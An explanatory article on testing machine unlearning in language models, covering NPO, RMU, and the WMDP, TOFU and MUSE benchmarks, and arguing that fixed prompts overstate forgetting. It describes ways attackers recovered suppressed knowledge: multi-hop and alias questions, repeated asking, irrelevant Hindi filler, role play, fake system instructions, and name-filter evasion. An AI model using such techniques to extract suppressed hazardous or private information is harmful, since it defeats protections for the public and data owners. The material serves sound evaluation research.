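# Testing unlearned language models with adaptive attackers instead of fixed prompts

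## What is machine unlearning, and how is it usually tested?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen part of its training data. In a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word), that part might be one person's biography, the text of a novel, or specialist knowledge about dangerous viruses. The model's other abilities should stay the same.

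Privacy law was the first motive for machine unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, but deleting a record from a database does not remove it from a model that has already memorised it. Unlearning fits the law poorly. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that the law treats deletion as yes-or-no, while existing checks on a model give only probabilistic assurance. Copyright was the next motive. The New York Times, for instance, sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training.

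The third motive is to remove hazardous knowledge. Developers normally train models to refuse dangerous requests, but carefully built prompts can get around this. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model without the knowledge could not reveal it even after a successful attack. Despite these motives, when Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *SoK* in June 2025, they found no commercial product that explicitly offered unlearning.

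### The standard: a model that never saw the data

The only sure way to make a model forget data is to train a new one from scratch on everything else. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data on which the model should keep performing. The retrained reference is the model trained from scratch without the forget set. It is the standard for real forgetting because any information it can still produce about the forget set must have come from elsewhere.

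Hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model from scratch without the data to be forgotten, and one retraining would not be enough, because deletion requests arrive at different times. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people whose GDPR requests arrive 31 days apart. The developer has 30 days to honour each request, so it must finish removing the first person's data before the second request arrives.

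Researchers therefore look for cheap approximations. Ren and colleagues write the ideal as a choice of output distribution $p_u$ for the unlearned model that minimises the distance $D(p_u, p^*)$, where $p^*$ is the output distribution of the retrained reference. But a developer who had $p^*$ would have no need to unlearn, so in practice the methods minimise a substitute:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)$$

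$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The forget loss $\mathcal{L}_f$ falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ is low when the model does well on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. The formula doesn't include the retrained reference, so a model can reach a very low loss and still be quite different from one that never saw the data. This is one reason testing is important.

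### Three methods

Gradient difference is the plainest version. Let $L(\mathcal{D};\theta)$ be the ordinary training loss on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, that is, the average negative log-probability of each correct token (a word or piece of a word). With $\mathcal{D}_f$ for the forget set and $\mathcal{D}_r$ for the retain set, the method minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}(\theta) = -L(\mathcal{D}_f;\theta) + L(\mathcal{D}_r;\theta)$$

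The minus sign reverses training on the forget set, a procedure known as gradient ascent, while the second term trains the model normally on the retain set. The first term has no lower bound, because a log-probability can fall indefinitely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent alone soon makes a model produce gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. The retain term helps, but unevenly. When Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, applied gradient difference to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, performance fell sharply on material closest to the forget set and hardly at all on general world facts.

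Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as the remedy, puts a floor under the loss. It borrows from preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse half: each forget-set answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ counts as an answer to avoid. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

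where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gave it before unlearning, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Write $r$ for the ratio of the two probabilities. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r=1$, the multiplier is 1, and NPO is simply gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely the multiplier shrinks towards zero, so examples that the model has already "forgotten" stop pushing on the weights. The brake is gentle: at $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Lee and colleagues used, an answer has to become ten billion times less likely before the multiplier drops to about 0.18. Practitioners usually add a retain loss as well. NPO remains in use, and *Extracting Forgotten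 Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) sets it out in the same form.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), from Li and colleagues, leaves the model's outputs out of the loss altogether. It works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

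where $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation at one chosen layer for token $t$, $h_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the same activation in the original model, $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text, $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction fixed at the start, $c$ sets how far to push along it, and $\alpha$ does the work of $\lambda$. On hazardous text the first term drags the activations towards a large, meaningless vector, which later layers have difficulty processing. On harmless text (Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles) the second term holds the activations where they were. The method changes only three layers, and its inventors themselves conceded that RMU perhaps obscures knowledge more than it unlearns it.

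### Three benchmarks

Most papers judge these methods with a static benchmark, a test with prompts and decoding settings fixed before the evaluator sees the unlearned model. Decoding is the step that turns the model's probabilities into text. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token, so it gives the same answer every time the evaluator repeats a prompt.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote them to cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related topics, so that the benchmark itself would not be a hazard. Each question has four options, and the evaluator counts whichever of the letters A to D has the highest score in the model's output as its answer. The model generates no text, so decoding settings don't affect the result. Li and colleagues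 reported in 2024 that the unlearning method RMU cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

WMDP has no retrained reference, because the models picked up the knowledge during their original training and nobody has retrained them without it. The target is instead the 25% accuracy of random guessing, though a model that had read plenty of ordinary biology and no virology papers would probably score higher than that on some of the questions.

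TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids the problem by using invented facts. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models (trained them further) on this small dataset. The task is then to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since no earlier training data contains these people, fine-tuning a fresh copy of the base model on the remaining authors is enough to produce the reference. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

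One TOFU score is ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the true answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's greedily decoded answer. Another is the truth ratio, which requires no generated text:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat{a}} P(\hat{a}\mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a}\mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

The numerator averages the probabilities of five wrong answers $\hat{a}$ to the question $q$, and the denominator is the probability of a paraphrase $\tilde{a}$ of the right answer. The exponents keep long answers from scoring lower because of their length. The ratio is low when the model favours the right answer. Evaluators compute it on every forget-set question for both the unlearned model and the reference, then compare the two sets of values with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The test's p-value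 is TOFU's measure of forget quality, and a value above 0.05 counts as success.

The four baseline methods of 2024 did badly by that measure. None reached a p-value of 0.05 when forgetting just two authors, and on the larger forget sets the models that scored well had become unusable. Even a high p-value means only that the test detected no difference between the two models on this one statistic, which is much weaker than showing that they are alike.

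MUSE uses real text instead of invented authors, drawing on BBC news articles from after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. Its base models had not trained on this material, so here too, producing a retrained reference model takes little compute. Of its six criteria, three concern the data owner (no verbatim copying, no knowledge of the content, no sign that the data was ever in training) and three concern the developer (general usefulness, handling large forget sets, handling repeated unlearning requests). To test for copying, the evaluator gives the model the opening of a forget-set passage and measures how much its continuation overlaps with the true one. To test for knowledge, the evaluator asks questions about the text and measures how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones. Each prompt contributes a single output to the score.

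The third criterion needs a membership inference attack, a procedure that guesses from the model's loss on a passage whether that passage was in the training data. Let AUC be the usual measure of how well the guesses separate forget-set passages from passages the model never saw, with 0.5 for pure chance. Then

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

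and a good method stays near zero. It can miss in either direction. If the loss on a patient's record remains low, the model still shows its training on the record. If the loss is abnormally high, that also gives the game away, because a model that had never met the record would have no reason to find it so improbable.

The results on news articles show why the reference matters:

| Model | Copying | Knowledge of forget set | PrivLeak | Knowledge of retain set |
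|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |

A reference model that never read the articles still scores 20.8 and 33.1, because its output shares some words with the correct text by chance and some answers can be guessed. Zero is therefore the wrong target, and NPO alone reaches it only by no longer answering anything, including questions about the material it was meant to retain. The model in the last row appears to have forgotten the articles when given the copying test, but it still answers questions about them far better than the reference model does.

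TOFU and MUSE can produce their references with little compute because they test facts learned in a brief round of fine-tuning. But Ren and colleagues observe that such facts are more separate from everything else a model has learned, and easier to control, than facts from its original training. Some of the measured forgetting may also be the ordinary loss of recent learning that any further training causes.

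### Suppression and removal

None of these scores can distinguish removal, where the knowledge is gone from the weights, from suppression, where it is still there but hard to elicit. For example, TOFU includes an invented author, Carmen Montenegro, who writes historical fiction. After unlearning, a model asked for her genre might give a probability of 0.90 to "I don't know", 0.06 to historical fiction, and 0.005 to each of five other genres (these numbers are made up). Greedy decoding would return "I don't know" every time, and the overlap score would be close to zero. Yet among the genres, the right answer would still rank first, twelve times as probable as any other. The truth ratio, ignoring the length adjustment, would be 0.005/0.06, or about 0.08. A model never trained on information about Montenegro should have no particular tendency to favor historical fiction, so its ratio should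 be somewhere near 1. Maini and colleagues call this sort of case an "illusion of forgetting". Because the right answer still has some probability, repeated sampling, as in *Leak@k* (2025), can produce it even when greedy decoding does not.

Output probabilities can also mislead, because a model might hold knowledge that its outputs don't reveal. To check for this, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the correct option from the activations of a model unlearned with RMU. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that RMU does more than hide information. Ren and colleagues nevertheless classify RMU as suppression, because it redirects the model's internal representation of hazardous text without aiming to erase the underlying knowledge. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as removal based on what the methods are meant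 to do, but attackers have since recovered supposedly deleted knowledge from models of both kinds.

Whether suppression is good enough depends first on what access outsiders have to the model. Users of a hosted chatbot have black-box access, meaning that they can send prompts and read replies. Suppression is enough for this case if it holds for every prompt they might think of and every reply the model might give, and if the service doesn't also return probabilities, which can reveal a suppressed answer. Anyone who downloads released weights has white-box access, meaning that they can inspect the activations, edit the weights and train the model further. They can recover a suppressed answer if they disable the mechanism that suppresses it, so the developer needs removal. A company that hosts its model but lets customers fine-tune it is closer to the white-box case.

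How thorough unlearning must be also depends on its purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, even from a company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers, whereas filtering out harmful knowledge may require only suppressing it in the output. For hazardous knowledge in released weights, even removal could fall short, because Barez and colleagues warn that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless facts it retained.

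## Why do fixed prompts overstate how much a model has forgotten?

A static benchmark measures how much an unlearned model leaks on average over prompts chosen in advance. Someone who wants to recover a forgotten fact needs only one prompt that works, so the average can be very low while the fact is still easy to get.

### The average and the maximum

Let $\ell(x)$ be the leakage in the model's reply to a prompt $x$, from 0 (the reply reveals nothing of the fact) to 1 (it reveals all of it). The designers draw $n$ prompts from some distribution $D$, such as plainly worded English questions, and the benchmark score is

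$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i) \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(x)]$$

An attacker who can try any prompt in a set $A$ gets

$$L_{\max} = \max_{x\in A}\,\ell(x)$$

If $A$ includes every prompt that $D$ can produce, $L_{\max}$ is at least as large as the average leakage over $D$. The two are equal only when every benchmark prompt causes as much leakage as the worst prompt the attacker can find.

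Suppose a model reveals a fact when asked with 1 of 100 phrasings of a question and refuses with the other 99. Its average leakage is 1%, but leakage is 100% for anyone who has found the right phrasing. An attacker who tried the phrasings in random order would need about 50 attempts on average, which a short script can make. If the same phrasing also works for other facts, the attacker has to find it only once.

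Even a benchmark with hundreds of prompts can miss leaks. If 1% of a very large pool of phrasings make the model reveal the supposedly forgotten information, a benchmark of 300 phrasings drawn at random from that pool has about a 5% chance of including none of them, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$.

The maximum needs a careful definition, though. Over all possible text it is always 1, since a prompt can contain the answer and ask the model to repeat it. The retrained reference would repeat the answer too, so what matters is the excess over the reference,

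$$\max_{x\in A}\,\left[\ell_u(x) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x)\right]$$

where $\ell_u$ is the leakage of the unlearned model and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ that of the reference. Luck can also inflate a maximum. On a question with four options, a model that guesses afresh under each of 20 phrasings will be right at least once 99.7% of the time. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the best phrasing on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half. A real attacker has a related problem, because without an answer key he must recognise the one true reply among a hundred. That is easy if the other 99 are refusals and hard if they are plausible inventions.

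### Methods tuned to pass

Developers can look at the public benchmark questions while they design a method. Suppose a team tries 20 settings and publishes the one with the lowest leakage score. Even if all 20 leak equally on average, the published score will probably be too low, because the chosen setting won partly by luck on those prompts. A method can also exploit some feature of the test that real questions lack, which makes the score almost useless as a measure of forgetting.

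The field relies on a few tests, which makes the overstatement worse. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested their methods with separate questions about forgotten and retained material. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers.

Thaker and colleagues showed that a system can score well on TOFU without unlearning anything. Nearly every question or answer in TOFU contains the full name of a fictitious author, so they left the model unchanged and added a filter that searched each question and reply for the names of the authors to be forgotten. If the filter found one, it returned a refusal. It blocked every question about the forgotten authors when there were 2 or 10 of them, and 99.7% when there were 20. It let through every question about the other authors. The only item it missed gave just an author's surname,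 which suggests that a person could easily get past the filter.

Thaker and colleagues' other example was a published method, Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (ECO), which trains a classifier to recognise questions about forgotten material and then scrambles the numerical form in which the model receives them. For WMDP, ECO's developers trained the classifier on benchmark questions rather than the texts WMDP supplies for unlearning. The standard evaluation software puts a line naming the subject before each question, and the retain-set subjects often had "college" in their names, while the hazardous ones did not. The classifier learned to rely on that word and sorted the questions perfectly. When Thaker and colleagues deleted the line, its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than chance.

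Filters can still be useful. Thaker and colleagues trained their own simple classifier on a separate portion of the WMDP questions, and it lowered accuracy on the biology questions to 31.7%, about as low as RMU had. But when they trained it on WMDP's unlearning texts instead, it classified the test questions no better than chance. The classifier could block test questions only after training on questions in the same format.

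### Ordinary changes to the questions

If the benchmark average were at least a good estimate of what normal users see, small, innocent changes to the prompts would make little difference. Thaker and colleagues tested this in 2024 under the weakest threat model they considered reasonable. They used only natural English questions on the benchmark's topic, with no optimised text, nonsense strings or access to the weights.

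One experiment on TOFU joined two questions into a single prompt, the first about a forgotten author and the second about a retained one. The retrained reference model made up an answer to the first and got the second right. The unlearned models tended to treat both authors alike. In the example given, a model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer either question, while ECO did not block the prompt and named the forgotten author correctly. However, most of the measurements concern the retained author, so the experiment is better evidence that unlearning damages useful answers than that unlearned models leak forgotten ones.

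The same is true of their change to WMDP. They took the harmless questions used to check that a model keeps its general knowledge and replaced one wrong option with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19, leaving the right option in place. Accuracy on college biology fell by 2% for the original Zephyr-7B model and by 20% for the version unlearned with RMU. Across all the academic subjects, it fell by 12% and 27% respectively. RMU seems to have made the model react to a word that is common in the forget set, whatever the question was about.

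In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025) later found leakage from questions that avoid the obvious words and reach the forgotten fact indirectly. If the target is Stephen King, a single-hop question asks who wrote *The Shining*. A two-hop question asks who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance, so the model must first identify the book and then its author. Alias questions use another name for the same person, such as Stephen Edwin King.

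Shah and colleagues build their questions from the model's own answers. Before unlearning, they ask the model about the target person and turn its replies into triplets such as (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*). They then ask about each new name, building a graph of connected facts. To limit the graph's size, they shrink the number of new entries at each step by a constant factor. With a factor of 0.8, a graph three steps deep had about 140 entries on average. Each path through the graph that ends at the target can become a question. They keep only questions that the model answered correctly before unlearning, so a later failure can't be because the model could never answer the question.

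Shah and colleagues ran the procedure on 12 methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, each with and without training on a retain set. On simple questions, their results agreed with earlier benchmarks about which methods worked best. Multi-hop and alias questions revealed failures that those benchmarks had missed, and multi-hop questions revealed more. They also examined the models' activations and found that direct questions mostly use a dominant route through the network, which unlearning disrupts, while multi-hop questions often use other routes that remain intact. This would explain why a model can fail a direct question and still answer a more complicated one.

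Indirect questions also make it harder to decide what counts as a leak. In the Jack Torrance example, the model needs the link between *The Shining* and its author, which it was supposed to forget. In other cases, it could infer the deleted fact from facts it was never meant to forget. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei and colleagues (2025) extracted the facts surrounding a deleted one, along with the model's confidence in them, and had a second language model judge whether the deleted fact could be inferred from them. They found that it often could, even when the model had low confidence in the surrounding facts, and concluded that current tests tend to overestimate unlearning. But a reference model retrained without the forget set might draw the same inference if it had learned the surrounding facts. In that case, the forget set was too small, and a better unlearning method would not fix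 the problem.

### Asking a second time

Benchmarks also usually ask each question once, in a fresh conversation, but many users ask again when they doubt an answer. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested this by unlearning the WMDP biology material from two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Zephyr-7B, and then asking each multiple-choice question twice.

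In one version they only asked the model to reconsider. In another they told it its answer was wrong and let it try again. In a third they also removed the wrong option, leaving three to choose from. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the Llama models. Its last column counts only the questions the model got wrong at first.

| Model | First answer | After a request to reconsider | Second try with the wrong option removed |
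|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 66.9 | 65.5 | 48.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0 | 41.5 | 67.5 |
| NPO | 24.9 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 25.4 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| RMU | 26.9 | 26.8 | 36.8 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 |

All four unlearned models appeared to have forgotten nearly everything on the usual one-question test. Asking the NPO model to reconsider almost doubled its accuracy, even though the request contained no information about the right answer. The effect was weaker on Zephyr, where plain NPO stayed at 25% and the version with retain-set training rose to 37%.

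Telling the model that it was wrong gave higher scores, but they need to be corrected for guessing. A model that knew nothing would score 50% over both rounds if it always changed its answer, since it would get a quarter right at first and then a third of the rest. The NPO model's 69.7% therefore doesn't show complete recovery, and the last column of the table is more useful. In that column, the gradient-ascent model scores higher than the original because the original retried only questions it had found too hard, while the unlearned model retried many that it had once known.

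A model that named the same letter every time would also score close to 25% in the first round. Removing that letter would then reveal what it still knew about the other three options. A more serious doubt about the experiment is that gradient ascent and NPO had badly damaged these models. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the Llama model fell from 57.4% to 24.8% under gradient ascent and to 27.7% under NPO. Part of the recovery may therefore come from the damaged models regaining a general ability to handle multiple-choice questions. Even then, 25% would be a poor measure of forgetting, because a model cannot pick the right option out of three 60% of the time without some knowledge of the subject.

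Pan and Wang also tried longer conversations, in which a simulated user asked several questions, confirmed or corrected each answer, and then put the test question. The gains were much smaller. The score for Llama unlearned with NPO rose from 25.3% to between 29% and 32%, depending on the conversation, and even a conversation about sociology raised it. For Zephyr, the format of the earlier questions mattered most, with multiple-choice questions raising the score more than open ones on the same topic.

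RMU did best across all these tests, but partly because the model stopped responding. The Llama model unlearned with RMU changed its answer only 18% of the time when told it was wrong, compared with 99% for the one unlearned with NPO. After a conversation about the forgotten biology, the RMU model's MMLU score dropped from 55.2% to 23.0%. Pan and Wang describe this as rigidity rather than erasure. When they unlearned more aggressively with the other methods, those models leaked less on the second try but also stopped revising their answers.

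### Multiple choice and open answers

A static benchmark also fixes the format of the answer. WMDP scores only the chosen letter, not what the model would write. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and used the WMDP biology questions to measure both the accuracy of the chosen letter and how well a freely written answer agreed with the correct answer from the original model. For the written answers, they put a few examples in the prompt to show the model the expected style.

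Models unlearned with NPO and RMU could have the same multiple-choice accuracy but differ greatly in how much correct information their written answers contained. In one example, both models picked the wrong letter, which WMDP counts as successful forgetting, and both wrote nonsense when asked to answer in words. A model that had never studied the topic would normally write a coherent wrong answer or say that it didn't know.

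The mismatch can also make a method look less effective. Some methods train the model to refuse forget-set questions. Such a model may still give the right letter the highest score, so the method does badly on a multiple-choice test of forgetting, even though a user who asked the model an open question would learn nothing. Fan and colleagues found that these methods all looked weak when judged by letter accuracy but varied widely when judged by their written answers. The more accurate format depends on who is using the model, because most chatbot users see only the written answer, whereas an attacker who can read the model's probabilities can also use the letter scores.

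The same problem affects tests of what the model has kept. NPO and RMU had similar scores on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but NPO did much worse at following instructions and solving written arithmetic problems. NPO's low leakage comes partly from a general loss of the ability to write answers, which multiple-choice tests alone don't measure.

### A list of hostile prompts is still a static test

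Adding jailbreak prompts, translations and trick questions to the benchmark makes the test harder, but the score still covers only the prompts on the list. Even the worst result among them is only a lower bound on $L_{\max}$. Once the list is public, developers can tune their methods against it, just as they did with the original questions.

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) give a real example of the average hiding the maximum. They rewrote the WMDP biology questions in many ways: as a conversation, as a poem, without technical terms, in other languages, and with irrelevant filler text in English, Latin or Hindi in front. They tested these versions on models unlearned with eight methods, including Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which trains a model to answer dangerous questions as a novice would.

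The Zephyr-7B model unlearned with ELM answered about 30% of the original questions correctly. Most rewritten versions of the questions barely changed its accuracy, but English and Latin filler raised it to about 40%. Hindi filler unrelated to biology raised it to 57.3%, not far below the model's 66.5% before unlearning. Hindi filler also raised the accuracy of other ELM models that Jang and colleagues tested, from 29% to 47% for Mistral-7B and from 33% to 54% for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

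When the highest-scoring letter is taken as the answer, the unlearned Zephyr model's accuracy averages about 33% over all 17 rewritten versions of the prompt, which is 8 percentage points above guessing. With one version of the prompt, it scored 32 points above guessing, compared with about 41 for the original model. A developer who reported only the average could therefore claim that the unlearned model kept roughly a fifth of its advantage over guessing, when the best prompt shows that it kept more than three quarters.

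ELM would have looked fairly robust if Jang and colleagues had left Hindi filler off their list. RMU looked robust, staying between 27% and 33% under every version of the prompts. Jang and colleagues also trained classifiers on the RMU model's activations and, like Li and colleagues before them, found no useful trace of the answers. Yet attackers who fitted their methods to RMU broke it, and Fan and colleagues found that RMU and its relatives were generally vulnerable to prompts built by an optimiser. Jang and colleagues therefore showed only that these particular prompts don't work on RMU.

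Hostile prompts can also expose much of what a model was meant to forget. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) attacked a small Llama model that had unlearned two TOFU authors. They used eight groups of attacks: role play, claims of authority, fake system instructions, direct requests, hypothetical framings, multiple choice, step-by-step answers and text completion. A second language model scored how much of the true answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and they counted any score above 0.2 as a successful attack. Besides NPO and RMU, they tested SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO, and AltPO, which also rewards the model for giving plausible false answers.

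| Method | Forget quality on TOFU | Average attack success | Weakest group of attacks | Strongest group of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% | 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% | 95.0% |

All four methods easily passed TOFU's threshold of 0.05 for forget quality, and SimNPO's score was almost perfect. Under attack, all four scored close to the 87.5% that the model scored before unlearning.

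Those percentages probably exaggerate the leakage. A threshold of 0.2 is low, and when one of the researchers checked ten replies by hand, the automatic verdict was right in seven. In one of the errors, the model had invented professions for an author's parents, and the judge still gave it 0.739, perhaps because the wording was so close to the true answer. Gupta and colleagues reported no attack score for a retrained reference model, which would also produce well-phrased inventions, so nobody can tell how far above zero the score would be without any leakage. The direct requests, which did little more than ask for a full factual answer, succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. Either the suppression was so weak that a small rewording undid it, or the judge was lenient with every kind of prompt. Forget quality also measures the probabilities of prepared answers, while attack success measures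 the content of new ones, so some of the gap between them comes from the change of measure.

Comparisons within the study depend less on the threshold and show why no fixed list of prompts is enough. Completion prompts were the strongest attack on RMU, at 95%, but one of the weaker attacks on NPO, at 72.5%. Gupta and colleagues also compared how much each model leaked on the same question under the same type of attack. The correlations between pairs of unlearning methods ranged from about zero to 0.29, so an evaluator who knows which attacks work on one unlearned model can predict little about which will work on another.

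They also asked the questions in seven other languages without any hostile framing, and only 2.95% of the replies counted as leaks. If translation had been the only attack, all four methods would have looked safe. In this test they measured leakage by word overlap with the true answer, which could miss a correct reply in another script if the reference answer was in English. Measured leakage was zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and highest in German, at 10%.

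Gupta and colleagues had another language model rewrite failed prompts and try again, so their prompts were not strictly fixed. But the search began from the same eight groups for every unlearning method and used no knowledge of how each model had been unlearned. Similarly, Shah and colleagues generate new questions for each model and person, but the questions come from the model before unlearning, and the same set is used for every unlearning method.

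How robust RMU looks can depend heavily on the prompts and the benchmark. It was the most stable method when Pan and Wang asked their questions twice, its results hardly changed under the prompts of Jang and colleagues, and it leaked the most in the study by Gupta and colleagues. These findings don't contradict one another, because Gupta and colleagues used TOFU instead of WMDP, and RMU already had the lowest forget quality on TOFU. But a reader who saw only one of the three studies would misjudge how robust RMU is.

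### When the average is the right measure

Most people who use a chatbot are not attacking it, so average leakage is a reasonable measure for them. A newspaper, for example, may want to know how often a model reproduces its articles to ordinary readers. The expected number of copies is the number of requests multiplied by the average leakage, and a phrasing that nobody uses adds nothing to it. Thaker and colleagues object to testing every method against every attack regardless of what the method was designed for. They accept that a method built to withstand arbitrary hostile text may reasonably preserve less of the model's usefulness than one that only has to handle natural questions.

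This defence of averages works only if the benchmark's prompts resemble what people type, and current benchmarks don't match that very closely. "Are you sure?" is among the most ordinary things to say to a chatbot, and it was enough to bring back part of the forgotten biology in Pan and Wang's experiment. Even a low average rate can also mean many leaks. At 1% leakage, ten million requests produce 100,000 leaks.

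An average over prompts is also appropriate only if harm adds up across users. For hazardous knowledge it doesn't, because one person who obtains the information may do more damage than a million who never wanted it. Private data is similar, since someone looking for a particular person's address will rephrase the question until it works, which takes no technical skill. Thaker and colleagues call such users "honest-but-curious". They ask only natural questions, but choose the ones most likely to extract the information. To account for them, an evaluator needs to measure the most that any natural question reveals rather than the average, but doesn't need to include optimised strings of characters.

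Even for ordinary users, the average can change after the test. If somebody posts a working prompt online, people with no interest in attacking the model can paste it in, and a phrasing that made up one in a million requests can become common. The developer can block that prompt once it is known, but if the model's weights have been released, the developer can't take back the copies people have already downloaded.

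## What does an attacker gain by knowing how the model was unlearned?

An adaptive attack is an attempt to recover what a model has unlearned, designed for one particular unlearning method by someone who knows how it works. The term comes from research on image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define it as an attack built after the developers have completely specified their defence. The attacker may use anything they know about the defence, within the limits of a threat model (a statement of what an attacker can see and do). If the developers change the defence, the evaluator needs a new attack.

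An attacker who knows how the model was unlearned can find a working attack faster. Thaker and colleagues, for example, left the model unchanged and added a filter that checked for the full names of the forgotten authors. An attacker who knows this can ask about an author by surname alone and will probably get past the filter on the first try. One who doesn't might try hundreds of hostile or translated questions that all contain the full name. A test that used only the uninformed attacker would make the filter look strong.

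Security researchers judge a defence against an attacker who knows its design, a rule that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Designs rarely stay secret, because developers publish them, employees change jobs, and outsiders can sometimes work out a method from the way a model behaves. A cipher can stay secure after its design is known because it also has a secret key, which its owner can replace, but an unlearned model with public weights has no such key.

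The attacker should also have plenty of computing power. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Tests of unlearning need some limit on the attacker's resources, though, since with unlimited computing and data an attacker could teach any model the forgotten facts from scratch. Athalye and colleagues also recommend running many attacks and counting the best result for each example. If two attacks each recover a different half of the forgotten facts, each scores only 50%, but an attacker who uses both recovers them all.

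### Defences that passed the wrong tests

Machine learning researchers learnt to test this way from adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a classifier mislabels them. The usual attack follows the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading conference, all said to withstand attackers with white-box access. Seven made the gradient useless without making the classifier much more robust. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly.

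One of these defences converted the brightness of each pixel into a string of ones and zeros. The conversion happens in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and the developers' own attack could not push the classifier's accuracy below 50%. Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient using a smooth approximation of the conversion, and accuracy fell to 0% with pixel changes of the same size.

An attack may therefore fail simply because the attack itself is flawed. Athalye and colleagues list some warning signs, such as an attack with full access doing worse than one that can only send queries. Likewise, if a white-box attack on an unlearned model recovers less information than plain questions do, the evaluator should suspect the attack before crediting the unlearning method.

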